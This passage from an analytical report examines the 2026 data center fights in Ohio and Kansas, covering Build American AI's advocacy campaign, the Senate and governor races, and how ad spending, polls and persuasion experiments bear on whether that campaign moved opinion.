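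A constitutional ban would be much stronger than a moratorium, because it would have no end date and the legislature could not repeal it without going back to the voters. It would also override any town that wanted a data center, including one near Piketon that hoped for the jobs. Build American AI could therefore oppose it without abandoning its standard of letting each community decide. Supporters can answer that power lines, electricity prices and rivers cross town boundaries, so a statewide vote is fairer. That argument is reasonable for electricity, since PJM's auction prices affect customers who live nowhere near a data center, but it is weaker for noise or the loss of a particular field.

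The group also has a practical reason to care about the petition, since a nonprofit of its kind can campaign on ballot measures much more freely than it can support candidates. If there is a referendum in 2027, an issue ad that improved opinion of data centers in 2026 could still help the amendment's opponents.

### Brown, Husted and the Senate seat

Jon Husted was appointed to the Senate after JD Vance became vice president, and in 2026 he was running to keep the seat. His opponent, Sherrod Brown, had held Ohio's other Senate seat for three terms before losing it in 2024. Democrats probably could not win a Senate majority without Ohio, according to the Associated Press article *Trump's Ohio rally gets quiet after he defends data centers* (2026).

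Brown's ads calling Husted the "face of data centers" cost $2.4 million, a figure that the news site Legis1 credits to the Washington Times. The ads targeted Husted's record as lieutenant governor, when he had helped attract data centers to Ohio, and Brown's allies repeatedly used that record against him. Across the country, campaigns and outside groups had spent more than $45 million on ads mentioning data centers by early September, according to MPR News' *Voters are fed up with data centers* (2026).

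The attack was effective because it needed no complicated argument about federal policy. Senators have little say over local projects, so a voter might reasonably ask what either man could do about one in Ohio. But Husted had a record from when he did have influence, and he could not easily deny it after presenting new investment as an achievement of the state government.

Husted responded with a bill on data centers but failed to advance it in the Senate. The attempt let him present himself as working on the problem, and President Trump later praised him for it, but it gave him no new protection to show voters. The position the Republican senatorial committee outlined in its August memo would have been a simpler reply.

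Senator Tim Scott, who chaired that committee, told reporters around the start of October that Brown's lead of "just a few points" had disappeared and the race was even. But the committee had also said the race was tied in mid-August. Husted may have fallen behind and then recovered, but party leaders also have reason to describe a close race as moving their way. Neither statement is good evidence that data centers were gaining or losing Husted votes.

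### Ramaswamy's moratorium

In the governor's race, the candidate who wanted to stop construction was the Republican, Vivek Ramaswamy, an entrepreneur and former presidential candidate. By early August he had called for a moratorium, Keith reported. His opponent was Amy Acton, a Democrat and former state health director.

Ramaswamy's position made it harder for other Republicans to describe moratoriums as a left-wing idea. It also went further than the party's Senate committee had advised. Ohio Republicans were asking people to vote on the same ballot for Husted, who was under attack for bringing data centers to the state, and Ramaswamy, who wanted to pause them.

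A business-minded candidate had reasons to take that risk. Governors have more influence over data centers than senators do, and voters who blame data centers for higher electricity bills will expect a governor to act. Supporting a temporary pause also lets a candidate respond to their anger without permanently opposing the industry.

### Trump's rally at Vandalia

On 3 October Trump held a rally at a high school in Vandalia, in southwestern Ohio, and spent several minutes defending data centers. He said his administration was trying to make sure they "benefit local communities" and told the crowd, "You can't just turn them off. They'll go to China." The Associated Press reported that the audience had responded enthusiastically to other policies but was much quieter during this part.

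People at a Trump rally are mostly his supporters, so their silence is a better sign of trouble for him than a hostile crowd elsewhere would be. But this is one reporter's impression of one crowd, and people can be quiet because they are bored. The setting didn't help either, since Trump was telling the region that its economy was booming days after a truck factory in nearby Springfield had laid off nearly 1,400 people.

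Trump also overlooked that most opponents wanted to limit new construction, as Ramaswamy's moratorium and Conserve Ohio's amendment would, and not to shut down data centers that were already running. A company that cannot build in one Ohio county is more likely to try another county or state than China, as Microsoft did in Wisconsin when it turned from Caledonia to Mount Pleasant. Trump's warning makes more sense if many states refuse at once, because companies would then have fewer good sites in the US.

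Trump said there was "so much money to be made for Ohio", but he did not say who would receive it.

### The vote in Ohio and the group's part in it

Kasler said Ohio voters "went against data centers" in November. The governor's race was a poor test of voters' views on data centers, because someone who wanted fewer of them could have chosen the Republican for his moratorium. The Senate candidates differed more clearly on the issue, but their campaigns were also about the cost of living, Trump and control of Congress.

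According to Ecarma's September article, some of Build American AI's online ads ran in Ohio, but it is unclear how much of the promised grassroots work the group did there. The ads also competed with a Senate campaign in which a well-known candidate was using data centers as a line of attack, so it would be hard to tell what they achieved even with a detailed record of the group's spending.

### The projects in Kansas

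Companies had made at least a dozen data center proposals in Kansas by the fall of 2026. The table lists five of them.

| Place | Developer | Plan | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Soto | Beale Infrastructure | Four buildings, $3 billion | Construction due to begin in May 2026 |
| Near Tonganoxie | Cloverleaf Infrastructure | 1,100 acres, with a power plant | Zoning hearing due in December 2026 |
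| Southwest of Topeka | Compass Datacenters | Ten buildings | Proposed |
| Barber County | Google-affiliated | Not specified | County approved it in August 2026 |
| Finney County | Triple Oak | Data center on farmland | Proposed |

Beale called the De Soto campus the first hyperscale data center announced in Kansas, according to IREI's *Beale Infrastructure announces hyperscale Kansas data center campus* (2026). The campus was already an issue in the Republican primary for governor. One candidate's campaign, O'Hara for Kansas, complained in *Kansas AI Data Center with Tax Incentive of $50 BILLION* that the city was rushing through a deal for a young company with no named customer. The complaint about secrecy resembles those in Wisconsin. But the $50 billion in the title is not a believable estimate of the tax savings, because it is more than 16 times the development value Beale gave for the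 entire campus.

Local officials near Topeka were interested in the property tax revenue, according to States Newsroom's *Kansans fear impacts of data centers despite promise of economic benefits* (2026). In Finney County, in the dry west of the state, the main question was water. According to Hays Post (2026), Triple Oak claimed that replacing farmland with a data center would cut the site's water use by 80%. That is possible if farmers now irrigate the land heavily and the data center mostly uses air for cooling. But Triple Oak said air cooling would not be enough in the hottest months, when nearby crops also need the most water. Like Port Washington's figure, the 80% covers only the site.

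The Kansas state government was defending data centers months before Build American AI arrived. In March 2026, the Kansas Department of Commerce's *DC Mythbuster One Pager* (2026) called extreme claims about water contamination false and said that data centers need not harm the grid if properly designed. One of its sources was a blog by Schneider Electric, which sells power equipment to data centers. The sheet's claims about the grid depend on good rules, so a Kansan could accept them and still want to pause construction until those rules exist.

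### County and city fights

Some places paused data center development. In June 2026, Geary County stopped accepting and approving certain data center applications for a year while it decided whether to regulate or ban them, according to *County Commission approves moratorium on data center development* (Terrill, 2026). The order also covered alternative energy projects. People in rural Kansas can see a nearby data center much as they see a wind or solar farm, because in both cases an outside company wants a lot of land and a few landowners receive most of the money.

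Leavenworth County had a shorter moratorium of 90 days. On 5 August, the day after the primaries, commissioners voted three to two against extending it, according to the Tonganoxie Mirror's *Leavenworth County Commission lifts moratorium on data center by 3-2 vote* (2026). This allowed Cloverleaf to continue with Project Bluestem, its proposed data center and power plant near Tonganoxie.

The county adopted rules only on 2 December. Data centers there now need a special zoning district and must meet noise limits, and developers must plan to remove equipment and restore the land when a site closes. Kaminski (2026) reported in *Kansas livestock producers, Leavenworth County join movement to restrict data center development* that the rules do not apply retroactively, although Cloverleaf can choose to follow them. A longer moratorium might have let the county finish its rules before it had to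 deal with the project that had made them seem necessary.

Mike Stieben, the commissioner who had proposed the extension, blamed the state's tax exemption for bringing developers to Kansas. He said they "prey" on rural areas because land is cheap and there are few regulations. Members of the Kansas Livestock Association, which represents about 5,600 producers, were divided over data centers, and some saw an opportunity to sell land.

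In November, voters in Americus, El Dorado, Emporia and Ottawa approved some form of temporary ban on data centers. These votes are clearer evidence of opinion than the governor's race because they were only about data centers. But all four cities are small and already had a reason to hold a vote, so the results do not show how the whole state would vote.

### The tax exemption that both candidates supported

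Both nominees for governor had voted for Senate Bill 98, the law that Stieben blamed. The law, passed in April 2025, exempts large data centers from state and local sales tax for 20 years. To qualify, a developer must invest at least $250 million over five years, create 20 jobs within two years, buy electricity from local utilities for ten years and conserve water. These minimums work out to $12.5 million of investment per job, close to the ratios in Wisconsin and Illinois.

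The bill began as a request from NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Google, Meta, Amazon and OpenAI. It passed the Senate 26 to 8 and the House 85 to 37, and Democratic Governor Laura Kelly signed it, according to Salina Post's *Debate about Kansas law incentivizing data center construction charges up governor's race* (2026). Its supporters assumed that no data center would come to a state without such an exemption. Eighteen months later, both candidates were explaining their votes to a much less enthusiastic public.

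### The Kansas primaries

Term limits barred Kelly from running again. On the Democratic side, state senator Cindy Holscher, who called for a statewide moratorium, beat Ethan Corson, a fellow legislator whom Kelly had endorsed. Democracy Now!'s *Focus Is on Affordability* called the data center fight a defining issue. A Kansas Reflector column reprinted in the Kansas Press Association's *The AI data center push has roiled Kansas politics* (2026) said Holscher's support for a moratorium had helped her win.

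Holscher said she had changed her mind after holding about 80 town halls, where people worried about water, electricity rates and farmland. She also talked to teachers about losing jobs to AI, which she thought politicians discussed too little. She said Kansas could still take part in the data center boom once it had stronger protections.

Republican candidates had also argued over a moratorium, but the leading ones emphasized conditions for building more. A group linked to the businessman Philip Sarnecki attacked Ty Masterson, the president of the state Senate, for his vote on the tax exemption. Sarnecki proposed letting local governments decide, provided a project did not strain the water supply, raise electricity bills or take land through eminent domain, according to Salina Post (2026). Masterson answered with a similar list and said, "Folks build here on our terms or they don't build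 here." Masterson won the primary with Trump's support.

### Holscher against Masterson

Masterson's platform was close to Build American AI's four standards. His "Kansas Ratepayer Protection Pledge" promised that data centers would pay the full cost of their electricity and that the state would protect its water. He wanted local officials to make the final decision on each project, and he opposed using eminent domain to get land for data centers. He also wanted the Kansas Corporation Commission to confirm in every utility rate case that data centers were paying their costs. Evergy's tariff was already designed to recover those costs, but a law would make the requirement harder for a future commission to abandon.

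He also used the group's national argument, saying that America would either win the AI race or "hand it to China". Voters in Kansas therefore had a choice between the sort of policy that Build American AI recommended and a statewide pause.

The candidates' stated positions gave voters a clear choice, but voters did not necessarily trust either candidate. Rebecca Davis, who opposed the project near Tonganoxie, told KSHB that data centers were the defining issue for her (*Masterson, Holscher diverge on data centers as Kansas governor's race heats up*, 2026). Another resident, Amy Phillips, disliked both candidates and did not think Holscher had made up for her 2025 vote by changing her mind. Masterson called Holscher a flip-flopper, and Holscher called him a "stooge for big tech" and attacked him for taking industry money.

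Data centers divided Republicans too. Just before the election, *In Kansas, a data center backlash is uniting voters* (Gardenswartz, 2026) found some Trump supporters turning against the president over the issue. They were worried about health and farmland as well as utility bills, so Masterson's promises about electricity would not have answered all their concerns.

Holscher beat Masterson by fewer than 8,000 votes, in a race that news organizations did not call until 12 November. Gibbs (2026), in *Republican backed by pro-data center group loses tight governor race*, reports that there is no direct evidence that data centers decided it. In an election that close, they could easily have decided it, but so could the cost of living, Trump's popularity or the national swing to the Democrats. The result does show that a candidate could campaign for a statewide moratorium in a conservative state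 and win.

### The network's money in Kansas

Building the Future, a committee that Build American AI launched in August, reportedly spent $1.5 million supporting Masterson, in addition to its federal spending. In early October, Holscher criticized the technology industry for spending about $1 million to support Masterson. That figure may have been an earlier count of some of the same money.

On 31 August, Build American AI told Axios that it was focusing on issues "for now" and not on specific races. Within nine weeks, its new committee was a significant supporter of one candidate for governor. A Kansan who saw an issue ad about data centers and then an ad for Masterson could have been hearing from two parts of the same network. The statement to Axios may still have been true when it was made, since the nonprofit and the committee are separate organizations and plans can change.

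It's also possible that the ads for Masterson had little to do with data centers. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) examined more than 300 online video campaigns and found that ads from Leading the Future's network often did not mention AI. One praised a Utah Democrat for opposing Trump's movement, while another called a Texas Republican a "MAGA warrior". If the Kansas ads were similar, the $1.5 million was meant to help a friendly candidate win, not necessarily to change anyone's opinion of data centers.

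The nonprofit's own work is harder to follow. Ecarma reported that its online ads were also concentrated on Kansas. A week before the election, *National political action committees pour money into Kansas data center politics* (O'Shea Becker, 2026) described money and messages arriving from national groups. It is unclear whether Build American AI did any grassroots work in Kansas beyond collecting names online.

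### What the Kansas legislature may do in 2027

Holscher, who takes office in January 2027, has proposed a temporary pause, but she will probably need legislators to pass it. Republicans have a large majority in the state Senate, whose members were not up for election in 2026, and many of them voted for the tax exemption. Kaminski reported that nobody had proposed statewide regulations as of 4 December.

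A moratorium would have some support in both parties. A bipartisan group of lawmakers opposes hyperscale construction, according to States Newsroom's *Kansas Democrats face political consequences for embracing public uprising against data centers* (2026). But narrower rules look easier to pass. Both candidates for governor wanted to protect water supplies and other electricity customers, and Masterson's proposal for regular checks by the Corporation Commission could survive his defeat.

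The Livestock Association has also given legislators a possible compromise. At its annual convention in November, which included speakers from the data center industry, it decided to support limits that would protect neighboring landowners. It also wants developers to set aside enough money to restore the land after a data center closes, and it encourages closed-loop cooling. These proposals are more specific than Build American AI's standards and would not stop construction. A Republican legislator may find it easier to accept restrictions from an association of ranchers than from a Democratic governor.

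The industry's biggest concern could be the tax exemption. Legislators could keep approving data centers but stop subsidizing them, which would satisfy some conservatives as well as opponents like Stieben.

### Why start in Ohio and Kansas

Ohio was an obvious choice for a campaign meant to have national influence because it had a Senate race that could help decide control of Congress, a large data center industry and a possible 2027 referendum that could end most new construction.

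National politics explains the choice of Kansas less well. Trump won the state easily in 2024, and it was not central to the fight for the Senate. The open governorship did make Kansas competitive in 2026. The Washington Examiner's *Trumpworld gets behind Ty Masterson in Kansas governor's race* reported that Republicans saw the race as one of their best chances to take a governorship from the Democrats. Axios therefore had some reason to call Kansas a battleground, but the contest was for control of the state government.

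The timing supports the same reading, since Build American AI announced its campaign less than four weeks after Holscher won her primary on a promise to stop new projects. Kansas also had a generous tax exemption to defend, many proposals waiting for approval and few statewide rules specifically for data centers. Its population is about a quarter of Ohio's, so the same amount of advertising could reach a much larger share of its voters.

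Influencing policy in Kansas before companies had built much there could help the industry more than winning another argument in Ohio. If that was the plan, it started badly, because the network's candidate lost to a supporter of a moratorium. But the group had said from the start that its campaign would continue into the 2027 legislative sessions, when Holscher will have to turn her promise into law in Kansas.

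## How much was spent on each side and whether opinion moved

By 31 October 2026, campaigns and outside groups had spent $173 million on general election ads about data centers, almost all of them negative. Otterbein and Thompson (2026), in *Data centers fuel $173 million midterm ad war*, took these figures from AdImpact, which tracks political advertising. Democrats had spent $140 million, Republicans $28 million and independents $5 million. When Axios asked, AdImpact could not identify any commercial that made an overtly positive case for data centers, although Build American AI had announced its campaign two months earlier.

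### What the spending figures count

Democrats outspent Republicans five to one in the general election, but spending had been almost even earlier in the year. The NPR analysis of AdImpact's data, published by MPR News, found that of the $45 million spent from January to August, over $22 million supported Republicans and over $21 million supported Democrats. More than half of the Republican money went to Georgia, where the race for governor alone accounted for $12.8 million. Six of the nine ads there urged voters to reject Burt Jones, the Republican lieutenant governor, who lost a June runoff to another Republican. Much of the early Republican spending therefore went to a contest within the party.

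The $45 million and $173 million totals cover different sets of races, so the difference between them is not the spending for September and October. NPR's $45 million includes primaries but covers only races for governor, the House and the Senate. The later figure leaves out primaries but includes at least some state legislative races, one of which, in the Philadelphia suburbs, attracted more than $4 million. Still, spending was clearly growing fast. The number of ads mentioning data centers rose from a handful in January to 62 in June and about 164 in August.

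The definition of a data center ad matters even more. In August, AdImpact's *2026 Ad Messaging Snapshot* (2026) put the total at only $7.6 million. That figure covered just broadcast television, and AdImpact gives each ad at most three issue tags. An ad that accused Jones of corruption and briefly mentioned data centers might not get the tag, although NPR would count it. Even an ad with the tag might spend most of its 30 seconds on something else. So the $173 million doesn't measure how much campaigns paid to talk about data centers alone.

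Tech Oversight Project's *The AI Election* (2026) counts 136 races for federal office or governor with ads on "tech accountability". The group, which advocates stricter rules for large technology companies, cites estimates that such ads, including those about AI, cost about $60 million. That is less than half of what AdImpact says Democrats spent on ads about data centers, a narrower subject. State legislative races may explain part of the difference, but the two sources probably also use different criteria for which ads to include.

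The best count of online ads comes from Absecon Group, a political strategy firm. *AI Data Centers Emerge as a Hot Topic for Political Ads* (Greenwood, 2026) reported Absecon's finding that 717 candidates' campaigns had run ads mentioning data centers on Meta's platforms and YouTube. Of the 685 that took a clear position, 636 criticized data centers or wanted more regulation, and 10 defended them. Critics accounted for more than 99% of the spending, so the ten defenders spent less than $33,000 in total. Sherrod Brown's Senate campaign in Ohio spent the most, at $437,238.

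| Source of the count | Period in 2026 | Ads counted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| MPR News, using AdImpact data | January to August | Ads mentioning data centers in races for governor, House and Senate | Over $45 million |
| AdImpact | January to part of August | Broadcast television ads tagged "data centers" | $7.6 million |
| Absecon Group | Until September | Candidates' ads on Meta and YouTube | $3.26 million |
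| Otterbein and Thompson, using AdImpact data | General election, to 31 October | Ads about data centers by campaigns and outside groups | $173 million |

Data centers were still a small part of the election's advertising. Political advertisers spent more than $12 billion over the whole cycle (Greenwood, 2026, *How the 2026 Midterms Became a $12 Billion Cycle*). The $173 million in data center advertising was about 1.4% of that total. In August AdImpact ranked data centers 43rd of the 78 issues it tracked.

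But the spending was concentrated in the region where Build American AI was trying to change opinion, with about $95 million spent in Ohio, Michigan, Wisconsin and Pennsylvania. In Ohio, Democrats had spent nearly $28 million and Republicans nothing. If Build American AI had spent $5 million across its three states, that would be less than a fifth of what Democrats spent in Ohio.

Tech Oversight Project argues that the spending is evidence that criticizing data centers and technology companies works, because campaigns test their messages before paying to air them. That is reasonable for the largest advertisers, but most of the campaigns in Absecon's count spent less than $500 on these ads, which would not pay for much testing. Many may have copied a message that seemed to be working elsewhere.

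### Why AdImpact found no positive ads

At least two groups aired positive ads, so AdImpact's answer to Axios cannot mean that there were none. AdImpact's August snapshot describes an ad in which the Infrastructure Alliance of Texas linked the growth of data centers to Governor Greg Abbott. The Data Center Coalition was also paying for favorable television ads in several states. In *Pro-data center industry group behind ad campaign in Oregon, six other states*, Baumhardt (2026) found Federal Communications Commission records showing that the coalition's Virginia, Pennsylvania and North Carolina groups spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on television.

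The simplest explanation is that AdImpact counted only ads connected to elections. The coalition's ads named no candidates, so they could have run on television without being included in the count that Axios reported. The same could be true of Build American AI's issue ads. AdImpact might also have classified an ad calling for a national AI plan as an ad about AI or technology instead of data centers.

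Many of Build American AI's ads were online, and Ecarma found its ads in Meta's ad library. AdImpact tracks broadcast, cable and streaming television, according to the Washington Examiner's *The 2026 campaign ad spending arms race is already underway*. Absecon studied Meta's platforms but counted only candidates' campaigns. Both counts would therefore miss a Facebook ad that a nonprofit showed to people in Wichita. This explanation has the most direct evidence, since the ads are in the library.

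Researchers may also have classified some supportive ads as calls for regulation. That would be easy to do with an ad that accepts that developers will build but promises to make them pay for their own power. NPR found that ads for Ty Masterson in Kansas, whom Building the Future was supporting, made a promise of this kind about electricity costs. Build American AI's four standards would suit such an ad well. But the wording Ecarma quoted from Build American AI's own ads was about China, jobs and national AI rules, so this explanation fits the ads for Masterson better than it fits the nonprofit's known ads.

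The group may also have saved much of its money for the 2027 legislative sessions. In the 60 days before a general election, stations must offer candidates their lowest rates, but issue groups aren't entitled to those rates and have to compete with campaigns for the remaining time. A group that mainly wants to influence legislators could buy more advertising for the same money by waiting until January. Delay cannot be the whole explanation, though, because Ecarma found that the group was already advertising in the three states by 9 September.

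The same finding shows that Build American AI bought some ads, but not that it spent the "millions" it had announced. Tech Oversight Project's *AI Super PACs* (2026) contains another library, of ads by AI-funded groups. That library was last updated on 5 June, before the campaign began, and Tech Oversight Project warns that it cannot catalog every digital ad.

Television stations' public files could show some of what was spent. The coalition's campaign in North Carolina shows how much detail they can provide. NC Newsline reported that North Carolina Connects had spent $367,272 in about a month and bought 747 ad spots, 189 of them on Fox News. (Baumhardt writes of ads "across 189 channels", apparently a misreading of the same figure.) If all the money went on those spots, each cost about $490. At that price, a $2 million television campaign in Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin would have left about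 4,000 spots in the files. Anyone who checked them would probably notice a campaign of that size, but no news organization appears to have published a total for Build American AI in the three states.

### Other campaigns defending data centers

The industry had been advertising for months before Build American AI's announcement. In December 2025, Miller reported in *Data centers have a political problem* that technology companies were spending millions of dollars to improve the industry's image, alarmed that candidates had won elections by opposing data centers. A new AI trade group was giving members of Congress talking points and organizing visits to data centers. The Data Center Coalition had nearly tripled its lobbying spending from one quarter to the next.

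Meta ran one of the largest early campaigns. It spent more than $6 million on television ads in state capitals and Washington, according to the New York Times' *Meta Campaigns to Change Opinions on Data Centers* (2026). The choice of cities suggests Meta wanted to reach legislators and their staff as well as the public. One ad showed a diner, a farm and a high school football field in Altoona, Iowa, a town of 20,000 people with a Meta data center. The narrator says he grew up there and wanted his children to be able to do the same, according to Popular Science. The ad presents data center work as a replacement for lost industrial and farm jobs. Diane Papan, a California legislator, told the Times she worried that towns would commit to the industry and regret it ten years later.

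The Data Center Coalition's campaign covers more places. It began as Virginia Connects in 2024 and became America Connects in February 2026, as the coalition added groups in other states. One is Connected Ohio, so Ohioans could have seen favorable ads from two organizations. When Baumhardt checked the federal records in July, they did not yet show any television spending in Ohio.

Josh Levi, the coalition's president, told Heatmap for *Inside the Data Center Lobby's Quiet Ad Blitz* that the industry needed to communicate better because "silence breeds mistrust". But he would not say how much America Connects was spending, only that the money came from the data center "ecosystem generally", including developers and suppliers. Heatmap found that the groups' websites had no contact details and that a proxy firm had registered the web addresses, but it traced the groups through a tax filing.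 It also found that many of the videos appeared to be AI-generated but were not labeled as such. One aimed at Texas had more than 12 million views on YouTube, but Google did not disclose what any individual ad cost. Build American AI's YouTube spending could be equally hard to trace.

The Innovation Council had the largest announced budget, at $100 million. Bloomberg Law's *Group Plans $100 Million Midterm Effort to Back Trump AI Agenda* (March 2026) reported that a former deputy chief of staff in Trump's White House was starting the group to promote the administration's AI policies during the midterms. The $100 million was planned spending, and much of it could have gone to subjects other than data centers.

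| Campaign | Money | Places | Main message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build American AI | "Millions" planned, amount spent unknown | Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin first | Jobs and leadership in AI |
| Meta | More than $6 million on television | State capitals and Washington | Jobs in small towns |
| America Connects | $367,272 in North Carolina in about a month, national total undisclosed | At least eight states | Data centers pay their own costs |
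| Innovation Council | $100 million planned, amount spent unknown | Midterm races | Support for Trump's AI agenda |

Opposition grew while Meta's and the coalition's ads were running. Several million dollars of advertising about jobs and small towns had not been enough to reverse that trend, though opposition might have grown faster without the ads.

### What the national polls asked

Opposition to data centers rose from 49% earlier in the year to 61% in the summer, before Build American AI began its campaign, according to Annenberg polls cited in a PBS NewsHour report carried by OPB. Axios had reported the summer figure by 31 August, so neither the campaign nor the negative ads of September and October can have caused that increase.

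Other polls found even more opposition. The table gives the questions as news organizations described them.

| Poll | Time in 2026 | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annenberg | Earlier in the year | Building a data center in your community | 49% opposed |
| Gallup | May | Building data centers in your community | 71% opposed |
| Reuters/Ipsos | June | Data centers raising electricity costs | 77% concerned |
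| Annenberg | Summer | Building a data center in your community | 61% opposed |
| CNN/SSRS | September | The growing number of data centers being built for AI | Nearly 90% more concerned than excited |

The polls in the table do not form a single trend, because pollsters reach different kinds of people and offer different answer choices. If a poll offers "not sure" or "neither", for example, some people who would otherwise say they are opposed will choose it. Opposition to a local data center rose by 12 points over the year in Annenberg's polls, even though it appears to fall by ten points between Gallup's poll and Annenberg's summer poll.

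*Local opposition blocked or delayed $156bn of data centre projects in 2025* (Rijo, 2026) reported an even larger change, with opposition to nearby data centers rising from 42% of voters to 75% a year later. Opposition rose in each poll, though by different amounts. The rise that Marquette Law School measured in Wisconsin also came before August.

The CNN/SSRS poll came out after the campaign had begun, but it measured whether people were more concerned than excited about data centers, and someone who is more concerned can still accept one nearby if the developer pays for its power. Even a poll with the right question couldn't show a change on its own. The most useful evidence would be a later Annenberg or Gallup poll that repeated the pollster's earlier question exactly and reported separate results for Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin.

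A repeat poll would reliably detect only a large change. A poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about three percentage points, and the difference between two such polls has a margin of more than four. A drop from 61% to 59% would fall within that margin, while the 12-point rise in the Annenberg polls is well outside it if each poll sampled at least 1,000 people.

### What experiments have found about political ads

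Researchers have avoided some of these problems by choosing at random who sees a political ad. The people who see it should then be similar on average to those who do not, so any later difference in opinion between the two groups is probably due to the ad.

In one of the best-known tests of campaign advertising, Alan Gerber and colleagues worked with Texas Governor Rick Perry's reelection campaign in 2006. They randomized when about $2 million of advertising began in different media markets and how heavy the television advertising was, and interviewed about 1,000 voters a day. In *How Large and Long-lived Are the Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads?* (2011), they reported that the ads had a strong effect on support for Perry, but that it faded quickly.

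Later work found smaller effects. Alexander Coppock, Seth Hill and Lynn Vavreck tested 49 ads from the 2016 presidential election on 34,000 people and reported in 2020 that the average ad moved people's opinion of a candidate by about 0.05 points on a five-point scale. It made little difference whether the ad attacked or promoted someone, or whether a candidate or an outside group sponsored it.

Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 49 field experiments in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018). Most tested mail, phone calls or home visits, not television. On average, these contacts had no effect on which candidate people chose in a general election. Campaigns had more success in primaries and ballot measures, where voters could not simply follow their party.

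That exception matters for data centers because both parties are divided over them. Voters with no party position to follow may be more open to arguments about jobs or electricity bills, so an ad about data centers might persuade more people than an ad for a well-known presidential candidate.

But opponents of data centers were advertising too. In *Dynamic Public Opinion* (2010), Dennis Chong and James Druckman studied how people respond to competing arguments about policy questions, including a plan to manage urban growth. When people heard opposing arguments days or weeks apart, most gave more weight to the one they had heard last, because the effect of the earlier one had faded. A favorable ad in September could lose much of its effect to critical ads in October.

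The fading of the ads' effects also matters for the group's 2027 plans, because ads that ran before the election would probably have little influence on public opinion by the time legislators voted on data center bills, unless the group kept advertising.

None of these experiments tested Build American AI's ads, but they suggest that a realistic effect would be small. If the ads reached half the adults in a state and changed the minds of 2% of those people, opposition would fall by one percentage point, from 61% to 60%. To have a good chance of detecting that change, a pollster would need to interview about 38,000 people before the campaign and another 38,000 afterwards. An effect of that size could decide a very close referendum without being detectable in any poll in the table.

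### Why polls alone cannot isolate the campaign's effect

Even a very large poll would not show what caused a change in opinion. President Trump published his "let Data Reign" post the same day Build American AI announced its campaign. His support, rather than the group's ads, could have made some Republicans more favorable to data centers and some Democrats less so.

*Fox News’ pro-data center coverage explodes 420% following GOP warning* (Collins, 2026) reported that favorable coverage on the network surged after Republicans warned that the issue was helping Democrats. The 420% increase may have started from a very low level, but Fox News reaches many of the conservative voters whom the group also wanted to persuade. Counts of advertising would not include this coverage because the network does not charge the industry for it.

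Politicians also changed their messages. A Washington Post analysis of their newsletters and social media posts, described by FlowingData, found that Republicans emphasized the benefits of data centers until early 2026 and then became negative. Democrats were negative throughout and grew more so. By the end of the period, Republican messages may have been becoming more positive again. If Republican voters followed their politicians, polls could improve even if Build American AI's ads had no effect.

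Comparing the three campaign states with the rest of the country would remove some of these national influences, but the group did not choose its states at random. Ohio and Wisconsin were among the states with the heaviest negative advertising, and Kansas had a close race for governor in which data centers were a major issue. If opposition rose faster in these states than elsewhere, the group's ads might still have slowed the rise. If opposition fell after the election, the decline might be due to the end of the negative ads.

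Build American AI could have measured its effect much more accurately than any outsider. It could have shown its ads in a randomly chosen half of the towns or postal codes in each state and interviewed people in both halves before the campaign, just afterwards and several months later. Such a test would need many interviews, but it would separate the effect of the group's ads from that of Trump's post or Brown's commercials, which people in both halves would have seen. Meta also sells advertisers tests that compare people who saw an ad with a randomly chosen group who did not. The group does not appear to have published results from either kind of test.
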